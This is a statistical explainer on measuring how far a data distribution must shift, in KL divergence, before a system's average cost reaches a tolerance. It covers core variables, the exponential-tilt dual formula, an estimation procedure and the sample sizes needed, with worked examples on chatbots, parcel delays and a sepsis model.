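The nearest failing distribution for model A shows why 0.052 nats is so little. It gives every failed prompt a weight of 3.28 and every other prompt a weight of 0.93. The share of medical prompts rises only from 5% to 8.2%, but the failure rate doubles from 30% to 60% on medical prompts and more than triples from 1% to 3.4% on everyday prompts. Most of this shift comes from prompts within each category becoming harder in exactly the ways that make the model fail. A hospital that expects more medical prompts of the same difficulty is concerned with a different kind of shift.

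To describe that worry, the analyst chooses core variables, Z, whose distribution may change. Among cases with the same values of Z, everything else keeps the distribution it had in the test data. In the example, Z is the category, so the shares of the three categories may change while the mix of prompts within each category and the model's failure rate on them stay the same.

The chain rule for KL divergence splits any shift into these two kinds of change:

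KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_Z‖P_Z) + the average of KL(Q given Z ‖ P given Z).

The first term measures the change in the core variables. The second measures the change in everything else among cases with the same Z, averaged over the new distribution of Z. For model A's nearest failing distribution, the change in the mix of categories accounts for about 0.010 of the 0.052 nats, and changes within categories account for the other 0.042.

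If nothing may change within categories, the second term is zero. The average cost then depends only on the new distribution of Z and on the conditional risk r(Z), the average cost among cases that share the same Z. The restricted stability is

inf { KL(Q_Z‖P_Z) : average of r(Z) under Q_Z ≥ y }.

This is the original problem with r(Z) in place of R, so any method that can calculate one stability can calculate the other. The analyst usually has to estimate r(Z) with a fitted model, which adds its own error.

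Restricted stability is never lower than unrestricted stability, because the minimum runs over fewer distributions. In the example, the restriction raises A's stability to about 0.31 nats. It makes B's stability infinite, because B fails on fewer than 10% of prompts in every category.

Hu and colleagues arrived at the same remedy and explain simply why it works. For small shifts, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus a sensitivity term proportional to the standard deviation of the error rates across categories. In the example, that standard deviation is 6.3 percentage points for A and 1.5 for B, whereas the standard deviation of the raw right-or-wrong cost is 17 for both.

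Their experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. On a data set of adult incomes, an ordinarily trained model had an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst change in class shares that they allowed. Robust training against unrestricted reweighting had almost no effect, giving error rates of 15.4% and 30.4%. Robust training against changes in class shares alone gave 18.7% and 19.1%. The restriction made robustness achievable, but the model made more errors on data like the original.

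The core variables can range from none to a complete description of each case. With no core variables, r is the overall average, and the stability is infinite for any system that currently meets the tolerance. Adding a variable either lowers the stability or leaves it unchanged, because it allows all the earlier shifts and perhaps new ones. Li and colleagues describe the same range for worst-case subpopulations. Their most conservative choice includes every input and the true outcome, which restores the unrestricted measure.

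Core variables help only if they group together cases with different outcomes. With a right-or-wrong cost, if each prompt has one correct answer and the model always gives the same reply to it, the prompt's text determines whether the model fails. Using the full text as the core variable then makes r(Z) equal to the raw cost, and both chatbots are back at 0.052 nats.

### Testing one variable at a time

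Gupta and Rothenhäusler use the same restriction to find which variables a statistical result depends on. The variable-specific s-value of a parameter, such as an average effect, adds to the ordinary s-value the condition that everything else, given the chosen variable, stays as it was:

s_Z = sup { exp(−KL(Q‖P)) : the parameter is zero under Q, and Q given Z = P given Z }.

For an average, they prove that the calculation needs only the conditional average given Z, as with r(Z). A higher s-value means a less stable result, so the restriction can lower the s-value but not raise it.

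Anscombe's quartet shows how much it can matter to let only the distribution of x change. Under this restriction, the slope's s-value falls from 0.465 to 0 in the first data set but stays at 0.63 in the second. The points in the second data set follow a curve, so the slope of the best straight line depends on which part of the curve the data come from. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) gives the general reason. If a linear model is correct, changing only the distribution of the inputs cannot bring a nonzero slope to zero, so this version of the s-value also tests whether the model has the right form.

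Gupta and Rothenhäusler applied the measure to an American employment programme run between January 1976 and July 1977. The experiment randomly assigned 722 participants to the programme or a control group. The estimated average effect on 1978 earnings was $820, with a standard deviation of $492. For each background variable, Gupta and Rothenhäusler calculated how far its distribution would have to move to bring that effect to zero.

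| Variable allowed to change | s-value | Same result in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Earnings in 1975 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Education | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Hispanic | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Married | 0 | infinite |
| No degree | 0 | infinite |

A slightly different mix of ages could reduce the average effect to zero. Marriage has a value of zero because the estimated effect was positive for both married and unmarried participants, so no change in their proportions could eliminate the average effect. Gupta and Rothenhäusler count values above 0.85 as unstable, which here applies to age, earlier earnings and education. The 0.6 cut-off they recommended in an earlier version would pick the same three.

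These are also the only variables in the table with more than two values. The fitted effects can vary more when a variable has many values, and some of the differences may be noise, especially when the overall effect is less than two standard deviations from zero. The low stability for age may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of estimating effects by age.

A second test gives some reason to focus on the three variables. Gupta and Rothenhäusler split the participants into a subset of 445, for whom earlier researchers had extra earnings data, and the remaining 277. The estimated effect was $1,637 in the first group and −$848 in the second, so its sign did differ between two real groups with different backgrounds. They then tried to predict the effect in the first group from the second group plus a small sample of the first. Reweighting the data to match the first group's age, education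 and earlier earnings reduced the error, and matching all the background variables was hardly any better. Someone asking whether the programme would work in another city could start by collecting data on those three variables.

Testing variables one at a time can miss failures that depend on combinations of them. Suppose a model fails on 20% of young men and old women but never on old men or young women, and that the four groups are equally common. The failure rate is then 10% for each sex and each age group. If only age or only sex may change, the failure rate stays at 10% and never reaches a tolerance of 15%, so the stability is infinite. If both may change together, the failure rate reaches 15% when the two vulnerable groups grow from half of the cases to three quarters, a shift of 0.13 nats. In their data on warfarin doses, Li and colleagues found that the prediction error varied much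 more across combinations of age and race than across either alone.

### Changing a practice while the population stays the same

Sometimes the expected change is in what people do while the population stays the same, as when a hospital starts ordering a blood test more often for the same patients. If the test order is the only core variable, a shift towards more testing also raises the share of patients like those who used to get the test, such as older or sicker ones.

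*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) avoids this by dividing the variables into three sets. The user chooses the variables whose distribution must stay fixed and the variables whose distribution may change given the fixed ones. The remaining variables depend on the other two sets as they did in the test data. For the blood test, the mix of patients' demographics and disease status stays fixed, while the rate of testing for each kind of patient may change. The KL divergence then measures only the change in testing rates, averaged over that mix of patients.

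The authors start from a proportion of the test data, such as 60%, rather than from a tolerance. They look for the subsample of that size with the worst average loss, while keeping the original distribution of the fixed variables. Repeating this for many proportions gives a curve of accuracy against subsample size, which a user can use to find the size at which accuracy falls to an acceptable minimum.

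The method was tested on a model that diagnoses sepsis, with data from 278,947 emergency department visits at one hospital. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the laboratory test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst subsample with a testing rate of 23% contained 39% of the patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital roughly matched its estimated accuracy on that subsample.

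This result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals, and the comparison used the second hospital's testing rate to pick the point on the curve. The method guarantees only that accuracy will be no worse than the estimate, so the close match suggests that the real change was close to the worst case. The confidence interval around the estimate may also be unreliable, because Li and colleagues argue that the statistical correction behind it contains a mistake and that the estimator does not remove bias as intended.

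Subbaswamy and colleagues also used the worst subsamples to describe when the model would be unsafe. In smaller subsamples, having sepsis was less strongly linked to getting the test. The model would therefore do worst in hospitals that test widely rather than only testing patients who look ill, though even doubling the testing rate reduced its accuracy only slightly. It still did better on every subsample than qSOFA, a simple warning score that doctors already use. But these subsamples were the worst for the model itself, and a different shift might narrow its lead more. To find that shift, one would use the difference between the model's loss and qSOFA's as the cost.

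Even a well-chosen restriction can permit absurd changes. In its main example, *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) finds that the worst unlimited change in testing would have doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. *Parametric robustness sets* are meant to limit such changes by describing a shift with a few adjustable numbers, such as one that raises or lowers the testing rate. Stability is less prone to this problem because it measures the smallest shift that causes failure, not the worst shift, but even the smallest may be a change that no hospital would make.

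### Choosing the core variables

Restricted stability protects users only if behaviour given the core variables stays fixed. Model B has infinite stability when only the mix of categories can change, but if all its failure rates quadrupled, it would fail on 12.2% of prompts even if the mix stayed the same. Gupta and Rothenhäusler list this as a limitation of their work, since there is evidence that the relation between inputs and outcomes also shifts in practice.

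Adding core variables often makes the assumption more believable. Suppose a quarter of the medical prompts ask about doses, and model A fails on 60% of those and 20% of the rest. The average for medical prompts is still 30%, but it will rise if users ask about doses more often, which violates the assumption. Treating dose questions as a fourth category allows for this change, but it lowers A's stability from 0.31 to 0.19 nats, and the testers then have to estimate a failure rate from just 1.25% of the prompts. If they keep dividing, they end up with single prompts and the raw error rate.

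Most researchers choose core variables based on what they know tends to change. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping cases by their true class, by a finer category such as the type of flu, or by when and where they were collected, because cases that arise in the same circumstances are likely to become more or less common together. In the health survey, Namkoong and colleagues chose variables such as gender, education, working hours, nights in hospital and insurance coverage, because the population's demographic and economic make-up changes over time.

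To study an experiment in which Oregon offered health insurance by lottery, Spini used the six yes-or-no characteristics that the original researchers had already examined: whether a person was white, female, over 50, educated beyond high school, living in a city and a smoker. Together they define 64 groups. Reusing an existing list makes it harder to pick variables to get a good result, which matters because analysts can raise a stability score by leaving variables out. An analyst without such a list can get some of the same protection by choosing the variables before calculating any scores and using the same ones for every system.

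It also helps to choose variables that people can observe where the system will be used. Five of Spini's six characteristics appear in census data for other states, so he could compare the shift that would overturn a result with actual differences between populations. The sixth, smoking, which stood in for health, does not, so he had to guess how much it would add.

None of this gives a rule for deciding which variables belong on the list. When Namkoong and colleagues tried a second list of ten variables in the health survey, the measure differed between two models that later performed about equally well. They leave a principled way of choosing the variables to future research.

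## Compute the stability from recorded costs

After an analyst has chosen the cost, the tolerance and the core variables, the remaining calculation takes a few lines of code. A test with 10,000 cases has 10,000 weights to set, but the best weights always follow one formula with a single unknown.

### From many weights to one number

Let L be the weight of a case, meaning its likelihood ratio. Averaging ln L over the new distribution gives the same result as averaging L ln L over the baseline, so the problem is to

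minimise E[L ln L], with E[L] = 1 and E[LR] ≥ y,

where every average is over the baseline and no weight is negative.

Namkoong and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, which replace each constraint with a price. A price λ, zero or higher, rewards a higher average cost, and a price η applies to the total weight. The quantity to minimise becomes

E[L ln L] − λ(E[LR] − y) − η(E[L] − 1).

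For a failing distribution, the λ term is zero or negative and the η term is zero, so this quantity is at most the KL divergence. Its minimum is therefore a lower bound on the divergence of every failing distribution, for any allowed values of λ and η.

The advantage of this form is that each case's weight now appears in a term of its own, so one can minimise case by case. For a case with cost R, that term is

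L ln L − λRL − ηL.

Its derivative with respect to L is ln L + 1 − λR − η, which is zero when

L = exp(λR + η − 1).

At that weight the term equals −L. The lower limit is therefore λy + η − exp(η − 1) × E[exp(λR)]. It is highest when η = 1 − ln E[exp(λR)], which is also the value that makes the weights average 1. Substituting it leaves only λ, and the highest lower limit is the stability:

I_y = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − ln E[exp(λR)] }.

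This is the dual formula. The weights behind it are

L = exp(λR) / E[exp(λR)],

and the distribution they produce is the exponential tilt of the baseline.

To see that the limit is attainable, choose the λ at which the tilted average equals the tolerance:

E[R exp(λR)] / E[exp(λR)] = y.

The tilted distribution then fails the tolerance, and its KL divergence from the baseline, the tilted average of ln L, is λy − ln E[exp(λR)]. It is the failing distribution nearest the baseline. Any other distribution with the same average cost is further from the baseline by exactly its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. In the example with normal delays, the nearest failing distribution was 0.5 nats from the baseline. The narrower normal distribution with the same mean is 0.32 nats from the tilted one, so it is 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82 nats from the baseline.

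Under an exponential tilt, each extra unit of cost multiplies the weight by the same factor. For the courier with a tolerance of three days, λ is 0.196, so each extra day of delay multiplies a parcel's weight by 1.22. The five-day difference in delay between foreign and domestic parcels gives a factor of 2.67, the ratio of the weights found earlier, 2 and 0.75.

The tilt is the smallest change only because the constraint is on an average. If every case in the new distribution had to come from a chosen group, the smallest change would be to drop all other cases and keep the group's cases in their original proportions. *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) shows this with a similar calculation. As the courier's tolerance approaches six days, the highest possible, λ grows without limit and the tilt approaches a distribution of foreign parcels alone, which is also the smallest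 change when every parcel must be foreign.

Engineers also use the tilt to find failures. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) start with a generative model of driving scenarios and other system behaviour, then tilt it towards scenarios with a high score for likely failure, so that they can reserve compute-intensive simulations for those scenarios. They derive the tilt from the same minimisation, with the score in place of the cost. They prove that the method works only if failures tend to score higher than other outcomes. Stability doesn't depend on such a score because the analyst has already recorded the true cost of every case.

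### The procedure

To estimate the stability from n recorded costs, replace the average over the baseline with the average over the sample:

Î = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − ln[(1/n) × Σ exp(λR_i)] }.

The calculation has six steps.

1. List the costs. If only the core variables may change, list the estimated conditional risk r(Z) of each case instead.
2. Compare the tolerance with the mean and the largest cost. If the mean is at or above the tolerance, the stability is zero. If the largest cost is below the tolerance, the stability is infinite. If the two are equal, the stability is ln(n/k), where k is the number of cases with that cost. Stop in any of these situations.
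3. For a trial value of λ, give each case the weight exp(λR_i) and calculate the weighted average cost.
4. Double λ until the weighted average passes the tolerance. Then halve the interval between the last two values repeatedly, each time keeping the half that contains the solution.
5. Put the final λ into the formula for Î.
6. Divide the weights by their mean and look at which cases have gained weight.

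The search in step 4 cannot converge to a wrong answer, because the weighted average never falls as λ rises. Its slope is the variance of the cost under the current weights, which is never negative. Stopping early is fairly harmless, since any value of λ gives a lower bound on the estimate.

Large costs can cause overflow in step 3, because standard floating-point arithmetic cannot represent exp(λR) once λR exceeds about 709. Subtracting the largest cost from every cost and from the tolerance prevents this and leaves the answer unchanged. Gupta and Rothenhäusler use an equivalent form that needs no logarithm during the search. They minimise the sample mean of exp(λ(R − y)) over λ. The minimum is the s-value, and its negative logarithm is the stability. People who use the R language can also start from the package SWIM. According to *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (2021),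 it implements a method for finding, among the distributions that satisfy a chosen condition, the one closest to a baseline.

An analyst who has to estimate r(Z) needs separate records for fitting the estimate and for calculating the stability. In the health survey, Namkoong and colleagues trained each prediction model on 80% of the 2015 records and used another 10% to calibrate its probabilities. They used the next 5% to fit a random forest that predicted the model's errors from the core variables, and calculated the stability on the last 5%. If they had reused the forest's training records for this last step, the forest could have fitted chance errors in them. The conditional risk would then seem to vary more than it does, and the stability would come out too low.

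### The two chatbots

In the chatbot example, the costs are model A's failure rates on everyday, technical and medical prompts, weighted by each category's share of the data. The average of exp(λr) is

0.80 × exp(0.01λ) + 0.15 × exp(0.05λ) + 0.05 × exp(0.30λ).

With a tolerance of 10%, a search between 0 and 10 starts at λ = 5, where the tilted failure rate is 6.8%. The next trial, λ = 7.5, gives 10.4%, and the solution is about 7.26. At that value, the average above is 1.517, so the stability is 0.726 − ln 1.517 = 0.309 nats.

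In the nearest failing distribution, 57% of prompts are everyday, 14% technical and 29% medical. The medical prompts contribute 8.7 percentage points of the 10% failure rate. The share of technical prompts falls slightly, even though A does worse on them than on the average prompt, because the tilt adds weight only to categories with a failure rate above 5.7%. Raising the medical share and shrinking the other two categories in proportion would be simpler, and would require 29.5% medical prompts and a shift of 0.313 nats, so the nearest failing distribution is only slightly closer in this example. The procedure is more useful when there are dozens of categories and nobody can guess which should grow.

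Model B fails on at most 9% of prompts in any category, so step 2 immediately gives an infinite stability. Without that step, the search would never end, because the formula's value keeps rising with λ, from 3.95 at λ = 100 to 13.0 at λ = 1,000. As before, this result covers only changes in the mix of categories, and B can still fail if the prompts within them become harder.

*An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker way to plot stability against the tolerance than repeating the search for each tolerance. We choose a list of values for λ, calculate the tilted average for each, and treat that average as the tolerance. Each row of the table below is an exact point on model A's curve, calculated this way.

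| λ | Tolerance (tilted failure rate) | Share of medical prompts | Stability of model A, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.4% | 10% | 0.019 |
| 5 | 6.8% | 18% | 0.110 |
| 7.5 | 10.4% | 31% | 0.339 |
| 10 | 15.1% | 47% | 0.751 |
| 15 | 23.9% | 78% | 1.84 |
| 20 | 28.2% | 94% | 2.57 |

The curve ends at a tolerance of 30%, where every prompt is medical and the stability is ln 20, or 3.00 nats. λ is the slope of the curve at each point, so near a tolerance of 10%, raising the tolerance by one percentage point raises the stability by about 0.07 nats. The same table also gives the highest failure rate for any limit on the shift, which is the tolerance listed beside the stability equal to that limit.

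### Costs with a known distribution

For some distributions the formula has an exact solution, which is useful for checking code and for seeing what makes a system fragile. Suppose delays have an exponential distribution with rate 1, so their mean is one day, and the tolerance is two days. For λ below 1, the average of exp(λR) is 1/(1 − λ), and the quantity to maximise is 2λ + ln(1 − λ). Its derivative is zero at λ = 0.5, which gives

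I_y = 1 − ln 2 = 0.307 nats.

The nearest failing distribution is also exponential, with rate 0.5. For any tolerance y above the mean, the stability is y − 1 − ln y.

A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a stability of 0.5 nats at this tolerance. The exponential system is more fragile because its long right tail contains very late cases, and giving more weight to a few of them raises the average with only a small shift in the distribution. The gap widens at higher tolerances. At five days, the stability is 2.39 nats for the exponential distribution and 8 nats for the normal one.

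When the tolerance is close to the mean, the shape of the cost distribution hardly matters, and the squared margin divided by twice the variance is a good approximation for most costs. For the exponential distribution at 1.1 days, it gives 0.0050 nats, and the true value is 0.0047. But the approximation is poor at the tolerances people usually care about. For model A at 10%, it gives 0.60 nats, almost double the correct answer.

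The gamma distribution covers a wider range of shapes. With shape α and rate σ, its mean is α/σ, and the average of exp(λR) is (σ/(σ − λ))^α for λ below σ. The derivative of λy − α ln(σ/(σ − λ)) is y − α/(σ − λ), so the solution is λ = σ − α/y. Substituting it gives

I_y = σy − α − α ln(σy/α).

The nearest failing distribution is a gamma with the same shape and rate α/y. With α = 1, the formula reduces to the exponential one. (The 2024 version of the paper by Namkoong and colleagues has 1 where the first subtracted α should be. That cannot be right in general, because the stability would be α − 1 instead of zero when the tolerance equals the mean.)

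A gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 4 also has a mean of one day, but its standard deviation is half a day. At a tolerance of two days, the stability is 1.227 nats, exactly four times the figure for exponential delays. The average of four independent exponential delays has this gamma distribution, so the stability grows with the size of the unit, as it did for a day's parcels.

All of these formulas require the average of exp(λR) to be finite for some positive λ. It is infinite for a lognormal cost, whose right tail is heavier than any exponential one. The dual formula then reaches its maximum at λ = 0, and the stability is zero at every tolerance, because moving a tiny share of cases to very large costs can raise the average by any amount. A finite sample from a lognormal distribution will still produce a positive estimate, because the sample has a largest cost, so a positive estimate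 does not prove that the true stability is positive.

### The chance of a bad run

In large deviations theory, the same number measures how rarely chance alone produces a bad average. If m independent cases come from the unchanged baseline, the probability that their average cost reaches y is roughly exp(−m × I_y). Harald Cramér, a Swedish statistician who worked on insurance, published the result in 1938. Insurers need to know how likely the average claim on m policies is to exceed the premium.

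Half of the result has a short proof. For any λ ≥ 0, exp(λ × (total cost − my)) is at least 1 when the average cost reaches y and positive otherwise, so the probability of a bad run is at most its expected value. Because the cases are independent, that expected value is (E[exp(λR)] × exp(−λy)) to the power m. The λ that minimizes this value makes it exp(−m × I_y), which is an upper limit for every m. Fan, Grama and Liu (2012) prove in *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables* that, under a condition on the moments of the cost, no upper limit can shrink at a faster exponential rate.

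Suppose 20% of the courier's parcels are still foreign. The chance that 100 parcels average three days or more is at most exp(−10.5), or 1 in 35,000. The exact chance is 1 in 277,000, so the bound is eight times too high. The Bahadur–Rao theorem, stated in *Sample-path Large Deviations in Credit Risk* (2009), gives a closer estimate. For a continuous cost, the estimate divides the exponential by λ√(2πmv), where v is the variance of the cost under the tilt. If the costs lie on an evenly spaced grid with step d, (1 − exp(−λd))/d replaces λ. The courier's costs are five days apart, so d = 5 and the corrected estimate is 1 in 269,000.

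The smallest shift appears in this calculation because of Sanov's theorem, which Burenev and colleagues also explain. The probability that m baseline cases look like a sample from another distribution Q is roughly exp(−m × KL(Q‖P)). Among samples with a bad average, those that resemble the nearest failing distribution are by far the most likely. If model A's prompts formed a mix with a 10% expected failure rate by chance, about 29% of them would probably be medical.

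The calculation gives the probability that chance alone would produce an apparent shift if the baseline stayed the same, not the probability that the data will shift. A courier that wins a large export contract will see 40% foreign parcels, however improbable that was under the old mix. The link to probability also requires independent cases. Burenev and colleagues consider a sequence of zeros and ones in which each value tends to repeat, which makes extreme averages more likely than in an independent sequence. Similarly, a storm can delay a whole day's parcels together, so the single-parcel figure would understate the chance of a bad day.

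### Replacing KL divergence

KL divergence is one member of a family called f-divergences. Each member has a convex function f that is zero at L = 1, and the size of a reweighting is E[f(L)]. The steps of the derivation barely change. Namkoong and colleagues give the general result:

sup over λ ≥ 0 and all η of { λy + η − E[f*(λR + η)] },

where f*(s) is the highest value of sL − f(L) over all weights L. For KL divergence, f is L ln L − L + 1 and f*(s) is exp(s) − 1. Solving for η then brings back the earlier formula. With other choices η may not drop out so neatly, and the computer has to search over two numbers.

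The chi-squared divergence uses f(L) = (L − 1)². Its best weights rise in a straight line with the cost instead of exponentially:

L = 1 + (y − mean) × (R − mean) / variance.

If the line gives no case a negative weight, the stability is (y − mean)²/variance, so an analyst needs only the mean and variance of the costs. If some weights are negative, the analyst sets the weights of the cases with the lowest costs to zero and recalculates the line for the rest. The stability is then higher than the formula gives.

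Total variation uses f(L) = ½|L − 1|, which measures the share of cases that have to move. Replacing the lowest-cost cases with highest-cost ones raises the average cost while moving the fewest cases.

| Measure | Nearest mix for model A at 10% (everyday, technical, medical) | Stability of model A | Stability of the exponential cost at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 57%, 14%, 29% | 0.309 | 0.307 |
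| Chi-squared | 52%, 20%, 28% | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Total variation | 56%, 15%, 29% | 0.24 | 0 |

Each row uses a different scale, so figures can only be compared within a row. The share of technical prompts rises from 15% to 20% under chi-squared but falls under KL divergence, because chi-squared's linear weighting adds weight to every category that is worse than average, while KL's exponential weighting concentrates on the worst. Total variation is unsuitable for costs without an upper limit, since moving a tiny share of cases far enough into the tail always reaches the tolerance.

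Chi-squared divergence is less sensitive to extreme costs. In the exponential example, a delay of 10 days gets a weight of 74 under KL divergence and 10 under chi-squared. For the lognormal cost, the chi-squared stability is positive at any tolerance above the mean, while the KL stability is zero. Whether this lower sensitivity is an advantage depends on the users. If they fear a surge of extreme cases, the chi-squared stability will give them too much confidence, because chi-squared counts such a surge as a large shift.

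Namkoong and colleagues conjecture that the choice of divergence matters less for stability than for distributionally robust optimisation, because stability concerns a single number per case rather than the whole of the data. They leave a proper comparison to later work. The choice cannot change how systems rank when costs are right-or-wrong, but it can when costs are graded. Suppose two systems each have a mean delay of one day and a tolerance of two days. The first has exponential delays, and the second has normal delays with a standard deviation of 1.1 days. The second is more stable under KL divergence (0.413 against 0.307), but the first is more stable under chi-squared (1.00 against 0.92).

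## Check whether there is enough data

The procedure returns a number for any list of costs, however short, and an analyst can't tell from that number alone how far it may be from the true stability. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the tolerance. A sample that is ample for a tolerance just above the current average cost can be far too small for a tolerance of five times that average.

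### A few extreme costs decide the estimate

In a sample of 1,000 from the exponential delays with a mean of one day, about one delay exceeds 6.9 days. With a tolerance of five days, the nearest failing distribution is exponential with a mean of five days. Delays above 6.9 days make up 25% of its cases and contribute 60% of its average, so the estimate depends mostly on a range in which the sample has about one case. With a tolerance of two days, such delays make up only 3% of the nearest failing distribution's cases and contribute 14% of its average.

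More generally, about one delay in a sample of n exceeds ln n days. In the nearest failing distribution, a share exp(−ln n/y) = n^(−1/y) of cases exceeds that level. At a tolerance of y = 5 days, this share is 25% with 1,000 cases and still 6% with a million.

### The best rate any estimator can reach

Namkoong and colleagues asked whether a cleverer estimator could avoid this problem. They posed it as a minimax question. For each estimator, find the distribution in a stated class that gives it the largest average error. Then choose the estimator for which this worst error is smallest:

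M_n = inf over estimators Î of { sup over P in the class of E|Î − I_y(P)| }.

Their class consists of costs with gamma-like tails, where the chance of a cost above t falls roughly as exp(−σt). The decay rate is σ, and a shape bound α, between 0 and 1, limits how light the tail can be. The tolerance must be above 1/σ, and a distribution belongs to the class if it meets these conditions:

- The cost is never negative, and the average of exp(σR) is infinite.
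- The average of exp(λR) is at most σ/(σ − λ) for every λ from 0 up to σ, and the mean is at most 1/σ. This rules out tails heavier than the exponential distribution with rate σ.
- The λ that gives the stability is at most σ − α/y, its value for the gamma distribution with shape α and rate σ. This rules out tails much lighter than that gamma distribution.

For this class, the smallest achievable worst error shrinks as

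M_n ≈ n^(−min(1/2, α/(σy))),

apart from constants and powers of ln n. No estimator can do better, and the simple estimator Î reaches this rate. (The proof that nothing does better covers α above 1/2. The proof for Î works only if the search for λ stops at σ − α/y. Without that limit, Î is infinite whenever no recorded cost reaches the tolerance, which makes its average error infinite too.)

For the gamma distribution with shape α and rate σ, α/(σy) is the mean divided by the tolerance y. When the tolerance is less than twice the mean, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary average. At higher tolerances it shrinks more slowly. With σ = 1 and α = 0.9, the mean is 0.9 and the rates are as follows.

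| Tolerance | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4.7 times |
| 5 | 0.18 | 47 times |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2,200 times |

A larger σ means a lighter tail, but it makes estimation harder at a fixed tolerance, because the sample contains fewer costs near the tolerance.

The rate changes at twice the mean because the second moment of exp(λR) becomes infinite there. The estimator uses the sample average of exp(λR), whose standard error depends on the expected value of exp(2λR). That expected value is finite only if 2λ is below σ. For the gamma distribution, λ is σ − α/y, so the condition becomes σy < 2α. Above that point the sample average still converges to the expected value, but an occasional huge value makes it inaccurate. Then exp(λR) has finite moments only up to about the order β = σ/λ, and the average of n such values typically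 errs by about n^(1/β − 1). Substituting λ = σ − α/y gives n^(−α/(σy)), the rate in the theorem.

### Why no estimator can do better

The proof uses a method developed by the statistician Lucien Le Cam. It constructs two distributions that have different stabilities but are hard to tell apart from a sample. An estimator that was accurate for both could be used to identify which one produced the data, but the sample does not contain enough information to do that.

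At high tolerances, one distribution is a gamma distribution with a shape slightly above α. The other is identical up to a cost x₀, beyond which it has the same total probability but a density that falls slightly faster. Namkoong and colleagues set x₀ at about (ln n)/σ, so that a sample of n cases has at most about one cost beyond it. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then so small that all n cases together provide at most half a nat of evidence for telling them apart, however large n is. For one of the two distributions, any estimator will therefore be wrong by at least half the difference in their stability at least a quarter of the time.

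That difference is much larger than the difference between the distributions. The distributions differ by a probability of about exp(−σx₀), or 1/n, but the tilt multiplies the weight of a cost near x₀ by exp(λx₀), which raises the difference to about exp(−αx₀/y), or n^(−α/(σy)).

At low tolerances the proof instead pairs an exponential distribution with one whose decay rate is higher by a fraction proportional to 1/√n, except in the far tail. Their stabilities also differ by an amount proportional to 1/√n, which gives the usual rate.

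### Lighter tails and unknown tails

If the average of exp(λR) is finite for every λ, as it is for normally distributed costs and for any cost with an upper limit, the second moment is always finite. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n at any fixed tolerance below the highest possible cost, although the constant factor can be enormous.

To see how large, take the weights L of the nearest failing distribution. For large n, the standard error of the estimate is about

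√((E[L²] − 1)/n).

The dual formula is flat at its maximum, so small errors in λ hardly matter, and this is just the error in the logarithm of the average of exp(λR). *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014) uses the same formula for that logarithm. If the cost is normally distributed and the tolerance lies d standard deviations above the mean, E[L²] is exp(d²).

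| Margin, standard deviations | True stability, nats | Standard error with 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 690 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.23 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 million |

The formula is unreliable in the last row because a sample of 1,000 normally distributed costs contains only one or two that are more than three standard deviations above the mean. Rohwer and colleagues describe this limit as a critical tilt, a value of λ above which the largest cost in the sample dominates the average of exp(λR) and the estimate is uninformative. For normally distributed costs, the critical tilt grows in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the sample size, so doubling it from its value at 1,000 cases would take 10¹² cases.

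The curve is much easier to estimate when the loss has an upper limit that the sample reaches. Rohwer and colleagues drew only 20 values of a loss that is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and the estimated curve was close to the true one.

Losses without a known limit are the hardest case, because the theorem assumes σ is the same across the class, and an analyst rarely knows its value. Namkoong and colleagues show that if the class includes even two distributions whose decay rates differ by a fraction 1/ln n, where n is the number of cases, the worst-case error can shrink no faster than 1/ln n. Halving the error at that rate means squaring the number of cases, from 1,000 to a million and from a million to 10¹². The estimator doesn't use σ, so it may converge much faster for any one distribution. But an analyst who doesn't know σ can't tell how fast, and so can't guarantee a limit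 on the error.

*Estimating large deviation rate functions* (2015) proves that the estimated curve converges in probability to the true one as the sample grows. This supports the method, but it doesn't help someone with a fixed sample decide whether to trust the result.

### Simulations of the error

Namkoong and colleagues simulated exponential costs with decay rates of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 and a tolerance of 2. They repeated each simulation 40 times, with samples of up to 40,000. The error shrank more slowly at higher decay rates, as the theorem predicts. But these settings are close to the point where the convergence rate changes, and their exponents are between 0.45 and 0.5, so the simulations don't test the severe slowdown at high tolerances.

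Rohwer and colleagues had already covered a wider range, in work for physicists who estimate the same function. They drew 1,000 costs from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and repeated this 200 times. The estimates were accurate up to a tolerance of 2 and had very large error bars above it. The later theorem gives the same boundary for exponential costs.

Namkoong and colleagues also compared their estimator with one based on kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded cost with a small bell curve to get a smooth density. With a bandwidth (the width of the bell curves) of 0.1, the kernel estimator converged much more slowly than theirs on the exponential costs. In the queueing test, with a bandwidth of 100, its error was several orders of magnitude larger.

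Smoothing alone cannot explain these gaps. Smoothing with a normal curve of bandwidth h multiplies the average of exp(λR) by exp(λ²h²/2), so it lowers the estimate by at most λ²h²/2, where λ is the value found without smoothing. This bound is between 0.001 and 0.002 nats in the exponential simulation, well below the sampling error. The rest of the kernel estimator's error probably came from how it was computed, such as numerical integration that cut off the tail. The comparison is therefore a good reason to use the simpler estimator, which avoids numerical integration, but it is weak evidence that smoothing does harm.

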